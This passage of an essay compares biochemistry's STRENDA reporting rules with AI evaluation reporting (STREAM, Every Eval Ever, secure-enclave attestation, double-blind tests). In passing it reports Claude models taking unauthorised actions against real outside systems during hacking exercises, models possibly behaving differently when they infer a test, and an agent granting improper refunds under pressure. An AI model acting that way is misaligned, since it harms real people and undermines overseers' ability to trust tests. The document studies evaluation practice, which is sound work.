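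STREAM is also stricter about cross-references. An enzymologist can cite an earlier paper for an established method, but under STREAM a fact generally counts only if it appears in the model report itself. A developer has to repeat human experts' scores on a benchmark, for example, even if the benchmark's creators have already published them. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, and say many of the criteria take only a few sentences to meet.

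### The elicitation criteria beside Level 1A

Three of the 28 criteria cover how the testers set up the model. These criteria are the closest equivalent to the assay conditions in STRENDA's Level 1A.

| | STRENDA Level 1A | STREAM minimum | Added for STREAM full credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thing tested | Enzyme's name, sequence or accession number, species and isoenzyme | Model version, and whether it is the one released | Estimated difference in capability, if testers used only other versions |
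| Alterations | Shortened protein or added tag | Active safeguards, and any attempts to get past them | Effort put into those attempts, or the reason for making none |
| Conditions | Temperature, pH, buffer and counter-ion, salts and concentrations | Prompting, sampling strategy, tools, scaffold and any extra training | Prompt examples if possible, temperature setting, limits on tokens or time, and training data |

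STRENDA's Level 1A is more exact than STREAM. Its pH entry takes a number, and a program can check that the number is there. STREAM's full-credit level for elicitation requires "a high degree of detail", which only a person can judge. The sampling temperature and token limit also appear only at this level, so a report could earn half a point without giving either, whereas STRENDA requires both assay temperature and pH. STREAM's half credit seems too lenient, given how much the token budget can change a score.

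STREAM omits several conditions known to affect AI scores, including the memory limit, the company hosting the model and the number of attempts that crashed. These matter most for agents that work on a computer, while STREAM mainly concerns question-and-answer benchmarks. STREAM also has no criterion for depositing transcripts. Its closest criterion covers a single example question with a sample answer, whereas STRENDA's Level 1B states a preference for raw data.

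But Level 1A has no entry for how much effort the experimenters made. When a model scores low on a dangerous skill, readers need to know whether the testers spent an afternoon or several months on elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues' example answer describes six full-time researchers working for eight weeks. Level 1A also requires authors to declare a tag on a protein, but not to estimate how much the tag changes the enzyme. For full credit, STREAM requires an estimate of how much difference it makes when the tested model is not the released one. For o3, this would have told readers roughly how much of the gap between OpenAI's FrontierMath score and Epoch AI's came from the change of model.

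### Three model reports from spring 2025

In October 2025, Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They picked these reports partly because these were among the most detailed at the time, so an average report would probably have scored lower. All three reports came out before STREAM did, so the scores reflect what developers chose to publish without it.

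For most of the tests, two analysts separately scored every criterion and recorded their reasons. Only one did so at first for the Gemini report, because time was short. All three authors then discussed the scores and settled a few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to each company's safety team and considered any objections before finalising them. The three authors had also helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of the standard. They acknowledge that others could reasonably score some items differently.

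A single test cannot normally meet all 28 criteria, because some apply only to human graders, others apply only to automated ones, and the criteria for baselines depend on whether the test has human scores for comparison. This leaves at most 23, which is presumably why Reed and colleagues count 23 in their results. For each criterion, they took the best score that any of the three reports achieved on any test. By this measure, the reports fully met eight of the 23 criteria and partly met another eight.

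This combines the best parts of all three reports, which makes them look better than they were. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risks. The highest counts for any test were 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report.

The reports had different gaps. For the virology test that all three included, only the Gemini report gave labelled confidence intervals, and only the other two gave human experts' scores. The Gemini report compared the model with earlier Gemini models, which showed improvement but not whether the model was good enough to be worrying. When Reed and colleagues added published expert scores, the model outscored the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had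 taken a harder version of the virology test.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria, even partly. One criterion was to include an example question. Anthropic, for instance, described a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them, so readers could not tell whether the questions required memorised facts or planning. Another criterion was to state what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion.

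Elicitation was also among the seven criteria that no report even partly met. Reed and colleagues describe the missing information as "full details", but no report reached the minimum level, which calls for an account of the prompting, sampling strategy, tools and scaffold. This is somewhat less damning than it sounds, because a report must include every item required at the minimum level to earn the half point. One omission is enough to fail, as it was for the 11 enzyme papers in the Halling study. Reed and colleagues say that many model reports do give some basic information about elicitation.

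They suggest that developers may have left these gaps because they didn't think to include the information, or because they worried about helping attackers, revealing something commercially valuable or letting test questions leak into training data. A checklist would help most with the first of these reasons.

Reed and colleagues' overall impression is that model reports have become more detailed over time. Their scores cannot show whether STREAM contributed to this, because they scored no reports released after it was published. One test would be to score later reports from the same three developers by the same rules, and they recommend more analyses of this kind.

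### Every Eval Ever, a database that accepts gaps

STRENDA DB has an AI counterpart in Every Eval Ever, a shared file format and public repository that Batzner and colleagues described in June 2026. It covers AI evaluations in general, not only tests of dangerous skills. Each record describes one run and lists the source of the result, the model, the settings and the scores. An optional second file can hold every question and answer, including the steps an agent took and the tools it used.

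Contributors can avoid most of the typing because converters translate the log files of three widely used evaluation programs into the shared format. Volunteers have written other converters for public leaderboards. A validator then checks that the required fields are present and correctly formatted, and flags possible duplicates. Accepted records stay unchanged, and contributors address mistakes by adding a correction or retraction. If two sources give different scores for the same model, the repository keeps both.

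| | STRENDA DB | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|
| Usual source | The scientists who ran the assay | Papers, leaderboards and log files |
| Incomplete entries | No registry number until the author fills the gaps | Accepted, with unknown settings left blank |
| Raw data | Not accepted | Optional file of questions and answers |
| Size | 115 published datasets (August 2025) | More than 200,000 results (May 2026) |

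STRENDA DB has good information about each of its results, but it has very few of them. Every Eval Ever has a great many results because it does not depend on each tester to fill in a form. However, its entries have large gaps and can contain little more than a score. In 98% of rows, the company or service that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown.

More detailed records can help explain why results differ. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the answers one by one with published records. On one benchmark, the two runs followed the same procedure but used different questions because the data-processing software had changed the order of the rows. On another, the published answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced real answers and a low score. The total scores alone would have shown that the runs disagreed,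 but not why. Even the full records did not always show the cause when details of how the model was served were missing.

Sometimes a detail allows an exact conversion. Researchers who compress a language model often check for damage by measuring its perplexity, which is lower the better the model predicts a text:

perplexity = e^(L/N)

L is the model's total prediction error on the text and N is the text's length. One program gave the model Llama-2-7B a perplexity of 5.47, and another gave it 8.79 on the same text. The total error was identical, but the first program measured length in tokens and the second in words. The two figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word, since 5.47 to the power of 1.28 is about 8.8. Anyone who knows the units and the two lengths can convert between the figures, much like converting an IC50 into a Ki. Without that information, a reader might conclude that compression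 had badly damaged the model.

### What an empty field means

Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how much information was missing from records in Every Eval Ever. By June 2026 their collection held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. These results covered 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, of which 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one field needed to repeat the test.

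The software counts a combination as lacking if any field it checks is empty. For an ordinary test, it checks only two fields, the sampling temperature and the maximum number of tokens the model may write. For a test of an agent, it also checks the evaluation program, the plan of the run and the limits on the run.

| Field | Combinations where it is empty (%) |
|---|---|
| Maximum tokens | 95.6 |
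| Temperature | 93.9 |
| Plan of the run (agents only) | 100 |
| Limits on the run (agents only) | 100 |

The measure is lenient because it leaves out the wording of the prompt and the hardware, so the other 3.5% may not be repeatable either. It is also too strict for some tests. A program can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option, without having the model write anything. The temperature and token limit then don't affect the result, so leaving those fields empty doesn't make it harder to repeat.

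A bigger problem is that the software cannot distinguish a setting that nobody published from one that nobody copied into the database. Ghosh and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record and would appear on any platform using the same sources. This is true of platforms that share those sources, but a leaderboard may list only scores while the paper or model report behind it gives the settings.

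They also checked 28 documentation fields for each benchmark and found that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of them filled in. Much of this information comes from descriptions that another program writes from the benchmark's paper and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks used for GPT-5, those with a description were 93% complete and the rest 11%. The low median therefore mostly reflects the lack of automatic descriptions and is a poor measure of how well the creators documented their benchmarks.

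Batzner and colleagues find that an average of 23% of records include the temperature setting when each of the 31 source formats counts equally. In the Ghosh study, about 6% of combinations include it. The two collections differ, but the gap suggests that a few very large sources supply scores without settings and pull the overall figure down.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared 180 cases in which both the developer and an outside tester had reported a score for the same model and benchmark. On average, the outside testers' entries included 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' entries included 0.0%. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers report their settings less well. They may be right, but a rate of exactly zero could also mean that the developers' scores reached the database through tables that never include settings. At least one developer, OpenAI, has published some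 of its settings, such as the 256,000 tokens of context it allowed on SWE-bench.

The 96.5% is therefore a good measure of what someone can find in the database, but only a rough upper limit on what the original sources omitted. The true figure is unlikely to be higher, because the format leaves unknown settings blank. To find out how much lower it is, researchers would have to check a random sample of the empty fields against the original publications, much as Halling and colleagues read the enzyme papers themselves. Even then, the result would apply only to this collection, which over-represents English-language benchmarks and the largest models.

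Reed and colleagues read the original model reports and also found that the test settings were incomplete. Their sample was only three, but it shows that at least some of the gaps come from the developers and not from the database.

Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection have results from more than one kind of source. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. Scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

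Some of these disagreements may arise because organisations tested different models but reported them under the same name. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, one organisation reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and another reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 is a family of models of several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different ones. STRENDA's lists guard against the same mistake by having authors name the isoenzyme.

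Ghosh and colleagues do not give grades or set a pass mark. They worry that developers might present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when it shows only that the fields are filled in. They also doubt that evaluators would fill in another form by hand, since earlier forms of this kind have not been widely adopted. STRENDA DB's experience supports this doubt.

### Government guidance

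Government institutes have begun to publish advice on reporting, all of it voluntary. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), lists the minimum that the Canadian AI Safety Institute thinks evaluators should report: the purpose of the test and the kind of use it represents, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations and statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. The conflict-of-interest item would have covered OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath.

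The post uses a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly to show why results need uncertainty estimates. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival with 87 correct answers may not be better. The list is much less specific than Level 1A. It mentions the temperature setting and the prompts as examples but does not define a fixed set of fields. This seems deliberate, because ISED warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

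The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) gives outside evaluators more help with comparisons. It recommends always using the same grading rules for the models being compared, but allows different prompts if the aim is to find the most each model can do. Evaluators who adjust a test as they go should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers could then see whether a high score came after two attempts at a good prompt or after 50. The document does not cover tests of safeguards or of how a model tends to behave, so it offers little for many safety tests. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other guides.

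One of those guides is *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was open for public comment until 31 March 2026. The international network's July document still linked to that first draft. In August NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), on how to design an evaluation for a particular organisation's needs, and took comments until 6 October.

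NIST's work on documentation is closer to what STRENDA does. Its *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI Datasets* (2025) outlines templates that developers could use to describe their datasets and models consistently. NIST plans to pass the finished draft to a US standards committee, which could propose it to the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. From then on, NIST would have no more say than any other contributor. NIST has since produced an initial public draft, AI 300-1, with templates for both datasets and models.

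NIST's outline excludes whole AI systems, meaning a model together with the software around it, because there is less research on documenting them. It therefore omits the scaffold and tools, an important gap for anyone who wants to compare test results. NIST also left open how the templates should describe testing and asked reviewers for suggestions.

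## What a proprietary developer can withhold: system identity, settings and raw data

The first entries in STRENDA's Level 1A identify the enzyme, and the most useful is the protein's sequence, or an accession number readers can use to look it up. Another laboratory can order a gene that encodes that sequence, make the protein in bacteria and run its own assay. The copy may not be perfect, because cells can modify a protein after making it, but the laboratory does not need the original authors' help or permission.

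A commercial AI model usually has only a product name to identify it, which isn't enough to rebuild the model. The equivalent of an enzyme's sequence would be the weights, the billions of numbers that a model acquires in training. Most companies that sell access to their models keep the weights secret. An outside tester can therefore fill in the "model version" field of a checklist truthfully without knowing exactly what the test measured.

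### Buying an enzyme and renting a model

STRENDA accepts some commercial secrecy too. Beilstein-Institut's *STRENDA Guidelines* (2016) gave "commercial source" as an acceptable description of an enzyme's preparation, and the current version still does. An author who bought the enzyme may not know how the supplier purified it. Similarly, someone who tests a model by sending requests to a company's API may not know how the company trained it. A developer might ask why an AI evaluation shouldn't accept a company's name when a biochemistry journal accepts a supplier's.

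The Beilstein-Institut's *STRENDA Guidelines* let authors who bought an enzyme name the supplier instead of describing how it was made, but still call for the enzyme's identity and purity.

The buyer also has the enzyme itself. Without involving or telling the supplier, they can check its purity, analyse its sequence, freeze a portion and post some to a colleague who doubts the result. The INFOGEST ring trials depended on the organisers being able to send every laboratory the same material.

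Testing a model through an API is like mailing a substrate to an enzyme's supplier and getting a reaction rate back. The company runs every measurement on its own equipment, and the tester cannot keep a copy of the model for later tests. The company also receives every test question, which is a problem if the questions are meant to stay secret.

A purchased enzyme is therefore closer to an open model that the tester has downloaded. The user may know little about how either was made but can examine and share it. The downloaded model has the further advantage that its weights can be copied exactly and do not run out. STRENDA's acceptance of commercial preparations is a good precedent for letting a developer keep its training methods private, but it gives little support for accepting a product name as a model's full identity.

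### What a model name leaves out

A request to a named model such as "GPT-4o" goes to a service that includes the model's weights, a system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places before the user's message), misuse filters, sampling settings, and the software and hardware that run the model. The provider can change any of these without changing the name.

Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, examined the most detailed identifier they could find from a provider, the "system fingerprint" code that OpenAI returned with each answer. Between March and May 2026 they collected 69,600 of these codes from six model names, using one prompt, a temperature of 0 and a fixed random seed. If each name stood for a single set-up, it should have returned only one code. The most stable, a version of GPT-4o dated May 2024, returned 37 different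 codes, and GPT-4.1 returned 223. No code came with more than 18.8% of the answers under any name.

Much of this variation may come from servers and software that barely affect the answers, so OpenAI was not necessarily running 223 different models. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on, and an outsider cannot tell which changes matter, so the code does not identify the tested system. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface.

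Developers' own reports can be just as vague about test conditions. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the model's API name and "default sampling settings", so anyone repeating a test has to find out what the defaults were in March 2026. For SWE-Bench Pro, Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the average of five runs with "an internal version of the Antigravity harness", Google's own scaffold. Outsiders cannot run a scaffold they know only by name, just as the Halling study's "reaction buffer" was named but not described. On Terminal-Bench, by contrast, Google used the benchmark's default scaffold, which other testers also use.

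Each thing a developer withholds leaves a different gap in what readers can conclude.

| Withheld | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|
| Weights | Whether two tests under the same name measured the same model |
| System prompt | Whether good behaviour comes from the model or from instructions that another product might lack |
| Filters | Whether the model refused a request or a separate program blocked it |
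| Variant without safeguards | Whether a low score on a dangerous skill means that the model lacks the skill |
| Unpublished variants and runs | Whether the score is typical or the best of many |
| Models kept for internal use | What the developer's strongest system can do |

A developer can mislead readers by withholding how many variants it tested, even when every detail it publishes is true. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) cites a leading developer that tested 27 private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, and published the one with the top score. If all 27 had been equally good, chance alone would have put the best score about two standard deviations above the average. A checklist that covers only the published run would miss this, so it also needs an entry for the number of variants tested.

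A model can score higher with safeguards than without them. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model report in which the version with safeguards did better on two chemical and biological tests. They suggest that training a model not to refuse can damage its other abilities. A developer that reports only the score without safeguards may therefore understate the risk, so readers need both scores.

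Models for internal use are the largest gap, because outsiders may not know that there is anything to test. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Journals can make authors complete a checklist because authors want to publish, but they have no such leverage over a developer that is not ready to publish.

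### What progress curves and transcripts reveal

Whether or not a developer releases its model weights, it could publish the raw data from an evaluation, including every transcript, or only a total score.

In enzymology, the raw data for one experiment might be the product concentration, measured every ten seconds at each of eight substrate concentrations. With that small table, a reader can redraw the initial slopes, check whether the reaction stayed linear and fit a different equation, but couldn't tell if the buffer was at the wrong pH or the enzyme was impure.

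Transcripts can reveal much more, because they record many of the conditions as well as the result. A reader can regrade the answers, separate refusals from failures, and see whether the model found the solution online or ran out of time.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, using results for 13 models on the airline part of tau-bench, in which a model handles requests from simulated customers. A model's score was the share of tasks it solved in all five attempts. Kirgis and colleagues first looked for tasks that almost no model solved, or that more capable models failed more often. They then had two AI models read the transcripts and judge whether the official grade was right, and checked each question by hand.

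Kirgis and colleagues found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline policy that the model had to follow. Eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and another eight had errors in the database or the grading. When they removed the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

The size of the increase is partly a result of starting the search from failures. A score of 20.8% on 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% on the remaining 25 is 10, so the average model had reliably solved only 0.4 of the 25 faulty tasks. Removing tasks that nearly every model fails is bound to raise the average. A search that starts from failures will also tend to miss faults that give models undeserved credit. But the faults it found, which nobody could have found from the total scores, are probably real, since another team had independently reported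 many of them.

The transcripts also contained results that the benchmark did not measure. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the model to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, which would matter to an airline choosing between them.

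Transcripts have limits as raw data. An outsider who tests a model through an API records only the inputs and outputs, so the transcript will lack any hidden system prompt and may not show what a filter did. Someone would also have to run the model again to learn how it would have done with a larger token budget.

Publishing results for each task is a useful middle option between publishing only a total score and publishing full transcripts. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reanalysed results from two projects that do this, and says most benchmarks do not. It recommends a single file with a row for each combination of system and task, giving the outcome, model, scaffold and date. Readers can use this file to find tasks that every model fails, or to recalculate a score after someone discovers a faulty task, but they cannot see why a model failed. The file need not contain any questions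 or answers, so most of the reasons for keeping transcripts private do not apply to it.

### Reasons to keep transcripts private

Developers and benchmark creators have several reasons not to publish transcripts. Some of these reasons justify withholding transcripts from the public but not from an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential.

| Reason | Against publication | Against giving them to an auditor |
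|---|---|---|
| Test questions may enter training data | Strong while the test is in use | Weak, unless the auditor also trains models |
| Hazardous content | Strong | Weak if the auditor is vetted and secure |
| Methods of getting past safeguards | Strong while the methods still work | Weak if the auditor is vetted and secure |
| Trade secrets | Moderate, since redaction can remove some | Weak for transcripts, stronger for weights |
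| Personal data | Strong for real conversations, absent for invented ones | Moderate, and weaker once names are removed |
| Volume | Weak | Weak |

The worry about training data is well founded. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark questions in roughly half of the 31 models it examined. ISED points out that developers can use published questions to generate similar training material, so holding back a few may not be enough. The Canadian AI Safety Institute advises withholding a large proportion of the test. But old transcripts become safe to publish once testers retire the benchmark, so the worry justifies delaying publication but not permanent secrecy.

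For hazardous content, ISED distinguishes between the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developers of the tested system. Evaluators should tell the public how they built and checked a dangerous dataset, perhaps with harmless invented examples. Vetted recipients with a legitimate need could see the data itself. Details of a successful attack should go to the developer, who has to fix the weakness. Similarly, for internal models, Maheshwari and colleagues want developers to give regulators confidential information about possible insider threats without putting it in the public summary.

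Trade secrecy is a better argument for withholding weights than for withholding transcripts. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train, and that a leak could help criminals and hostile states. Transcripts do not contain the weights, though they may contain a private system prompt or details of a scaffold, which a developer could redact. A rival could use a large enough collection of transcripts to train an imitation of the model, but an auditor that builds no models has no such use for them.

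Volume is the weakest reason for withholding transcripts. A test with 500 tasks, five runs of each and a million tokens per run produces 2.5 billion tokens, or very roughly 10 gigabytes of text, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Reading that much text is harder than storing it. Kirgis and colleagues used AI models for most of the reading, and they acknowledge that the models make mistakes and can be expensive. An auditor could read a random sample, search for specific behaviour or check the models' output by hand, but only if the developer keeps the transcripts and makes them available.

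An auditor may still have conflicts of interest or poor security. Those are reasons to choose a different auditor, but a developer should not be the only one to decide whether an auditor is acceptable.

### Samples, statements and restricted access

The simplest compromise is to publish a redacted sample. STREAM lets developers black out major parts of an example question if readers can still see how complex the task is. McCaslin and colleagues' model answer omits the pathogen, the genes and the laboratory steps, but gives the approximate length of each missing passage and the question's difficulty percentile (54th). Readers can see that the test requires a detailed protocol rather than a multiple-choice answer, but they have to trust the developer that the sample is typical and the grading was sound.

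STREAM accepts a statement from an independent body in place of sensitive details. The statement shows that somebody outside the company has seen the material, but not necessarily that anyone repeated the test. Readers still depend on the body's competence and independence, and on the developer having handed over the right records. The statement is more useful if it specifies what the body received, what it checked and whether it ran anything itself.

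An institute with direct access to the model can run its own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has done this with Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes the collaborations as voluntary. Such access can include versions of the model that the public never gets.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns one of these tests. In a hacking exercise, the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported the incident in August, and in October it and Anthropic each published an analysis.

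A score for the number of exercises completed would not have revealed this behaviour. Analyses from both the tester and the developer also make it harder for either to play down an awkward finding. But a gap in the institute's original records could affect both analyses, and most readers cannot repeat the test because they cannot get the model without its safeguards.

Voluntary access can also stop. In September 2026 Anthropic reportedly did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern inside the institute and the British government. Later that month,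 *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the institute would not get new models from either company. These reports concern particular models and do not show that cooperation has ended permanently. Because an institute that tested one model may not have tested the next, a model report should name the outside testers and the version each received.

### Proving which model ran

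None of these arrangements lets an ordinary reader check that the tested model is the one on sale. Cryptography can help, starting with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the weights changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash.

A developer could publish hashes of the weights, system prompt and filter settings with every result, without revealing the files. An auditor who later inspected the files could confirm that they matched the hashes. The hashes would work somewhat like accession numbers for entries that only an auditor can open. However, publishing a file's hash does not prove that the developer used that file in the test.

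If the developer will not cooperate, outsiders can try to recognise a model by its answers, as a biochemist might recognise an enzyme by its kinetics. Ristea and Mavroudis describe LLMmap, which uses eight questions to tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy. Detecting a small change within one version is harder, because ordinary variation between servers can hide it. A provider that recognised the questions could also tune a new version to answer them like the old one, so this method is better at catching accidental changes than deliberate deception.

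Stronger proof requires special hardware. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. In a procedure called attestation, the chip calculates hashes of the software it loads when the enclave starts and signs them with a key derived from that secret. Outsiders can then check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. If the software is open source and always compiles to an identical file, they can also compile the code they have read and confirm that its hash matches.

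*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which a secure enclave ties a test result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, then publishes the signed result in a public log. In the proposed design, customers also use the model through an enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Customers could then verify that they are using the model that was tested, without seeing its weights.

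The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on ordinary processors at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. The cost per 100,000 tokens was $5.80, compared with $0.12 on the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. It scored 51.4% on MMLU, while a less compressed version on the graphics chip scored 58.9%. Other differences in the set-up contributed to the gap. The enclave can prove that one model is a compressed copy of another, but not that the two perform equally well.

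*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that a proof linking the tested model to the deployed one was one to four years away. It was unclear whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. The paper also judged that developers' unverified results alone provide "very little confidence".

Parts of the technology are already in commercial use. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service that runs a language model in a protected virtual machine. The service's public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. Customers can therefore check that the provider is using an approved prompt, even if they cannot read it.

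In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the developer and the outside testers could not see each other's confidential material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first of its kind for a proprietary model of this class. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-governmental auditor, tested the model with unpublished safety prompts from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts about harmful content in a local context. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK institute, had used only the old model GPT-2 and five questions, all of them public.

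In the new pilot, both sides checked the enclave's signed hash before sending in their encrypted files, and both had to approve the code before it ran. Each side could hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts could use only approved operations, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluators never saw the weights. OpenMined, the non-profit that wrote the software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google saw neither the prompts nor the model's responses. Trask and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or OpenMined, put the computing overhead below 5%, so the high overhead of the earlier prototype may no longer be a serious obstacle for models that fit on one chip.

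The pilot's guarantee fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude to break it, or if someone extracts the chip's secret key. Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the evaluators had to trust the chip manufacturers not to help Google. Outsiders also cannot inspect the lowest layers of the chips' software, because they are closed. Unless the public Gemini service attests to the same weights, its users cannot confirm that they are getting the model that Google put in the enclave.

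The pilot's privacy protections also kept raw data from the evaluators. They received only aggregate scores, and the partners shut the enclave down afterwards. An evaluator who suspected that half the tasks were faulty, as in the airline benchmark, would have had no transcripts to read. A future version could run an approved program inside the enclave to count refusals, crashes and grading errors, and release only the counts. But the evaluator would have to decide beforehand what to look for, whereas Kirgis and colleagues developed their questions by reading the transcripts.

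## Conditions that testers cannot hold fixed or do not know

An honest tester can fill in every field of a checklist and still mislead readers. The company that runs the model may change it the week after the test. A setting that everyone believed was off may have been on. The model may also infer that it is probably being tested and behave differently as a result. Disclosure alone does not solve these problems, because the tester either cannot hold the condition fixed or does not know its value.

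### When the system changes between tests

Enzymes change too, because some of the molecules in a stored sample gradually stop working. Suppose a laboratory uses its enzyme at 10 nanomolar, but a tenth of the molecules have become inactive in the freezer. Every rate will be 10% too low, and if the laboratory divides by the full 10 nanomolar, it will report a kcat of 90 per second instead of the true 100. The Km will still be right, because the remaining molecules work normally.

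This is one reason STRENDA's Level 1A covers storage. The Beilstein-Institut gives "less than 10% loss after 1 month" as an example of the optional statement on lost activity. A reviewer of the Halling study pointed to a stricter rule from the international union of biochemists, which implies that authors should report a kcat only if they have measured the concentration of working active sites. Four of the 11 papers broke this rule. Halling and colleagues note that the kcat values in three of them may be only lower bounds on the true values.

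The fingerprint codes that Ristea and Mavroudis collected showed that the service behind a model's name can change, even though the model's stored weights do not decay. An enzymologist can assume that storage lowers an enzyme's activity, but a change to an AI service can raise a score as easily as lower it. Once a provider retires a model, outsiders cannot test it again.

Testers also have to tell a real change from chance. In the SWE-bench study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the standard deviation between runs of the same model was more than 1.5 points. If it is 1.5, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. A model that scores 3 points lower in June than in March may therefore not have changed, because the drop would have to exceed about 4.2 points (1.96 × 2.1) to be significant at the 5% level. Averaging five runs on each date lowers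 that threshold to about 1.9 points.

Even a significant drop may come from the tester's own software or computers, which may have changed by June, rather than from the model. The tester can settle this by running a stored copy of an open model on both dates as a reference. If the stored model scores the same and the commercial model does not, the provider has probably changed something. If both scores fall, the tester should check the software and computers first.

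Some evaluations take weeks, so a provider could change the service partway through, and the tester would then be averaging results from two different systems. A checklist could therefore include the dates of the first and last runs, along with the model's scores on a few reference tasks at the start and end of the evaluation.

### When a reported setting is false

In September 2026 Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers four hacking exercises with Claude models. The prompts said that the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left internet access open, and the models took unauthorised action against real outside systems. The incidents involved seven runs, each lasting about 10 to 34 hours. One outside partner built all four exercises.

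A checklist completed at the time would have listed internet access as "none". That entry would have been wrong, but it would have been complete and plausible, and software like STRENDA DB's would have accepted it. Another laboratory that carefully followed the description would have run a different test from the original.

A misconfiguration that gives a model internet access can raise its score, so the result could overstate what the model can do without that access. In a safety test, the same misconfiguration turns a harmless exercise into one with real victims and gives the model mixed signals about whether the exercise is harmless. Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had both such mixed signals and no intended solution within its scope.

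The wrong setting also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic did not find one of the incidents, from January 2026, until August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. That search missed a set of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have had internet access. Anthropic found them while preparing material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently.

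Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to hacking. A first pass for traces of internet access, such as public IP addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude's review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This wider search was more reliable because it started from evidence in the transcripts rather than from people's beliefs about the settings. Anthropic could do it only because it had kept the transcripts.

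Halling and colleagues found a more ordinary version of the problem in reported pH values. Like the paper on the assay with formate, a second paper did not make clear whether the pH was that of the finished mixture. Two others described assays at a wide range of temperatures without explaining how the experimenters had dealt with pH.

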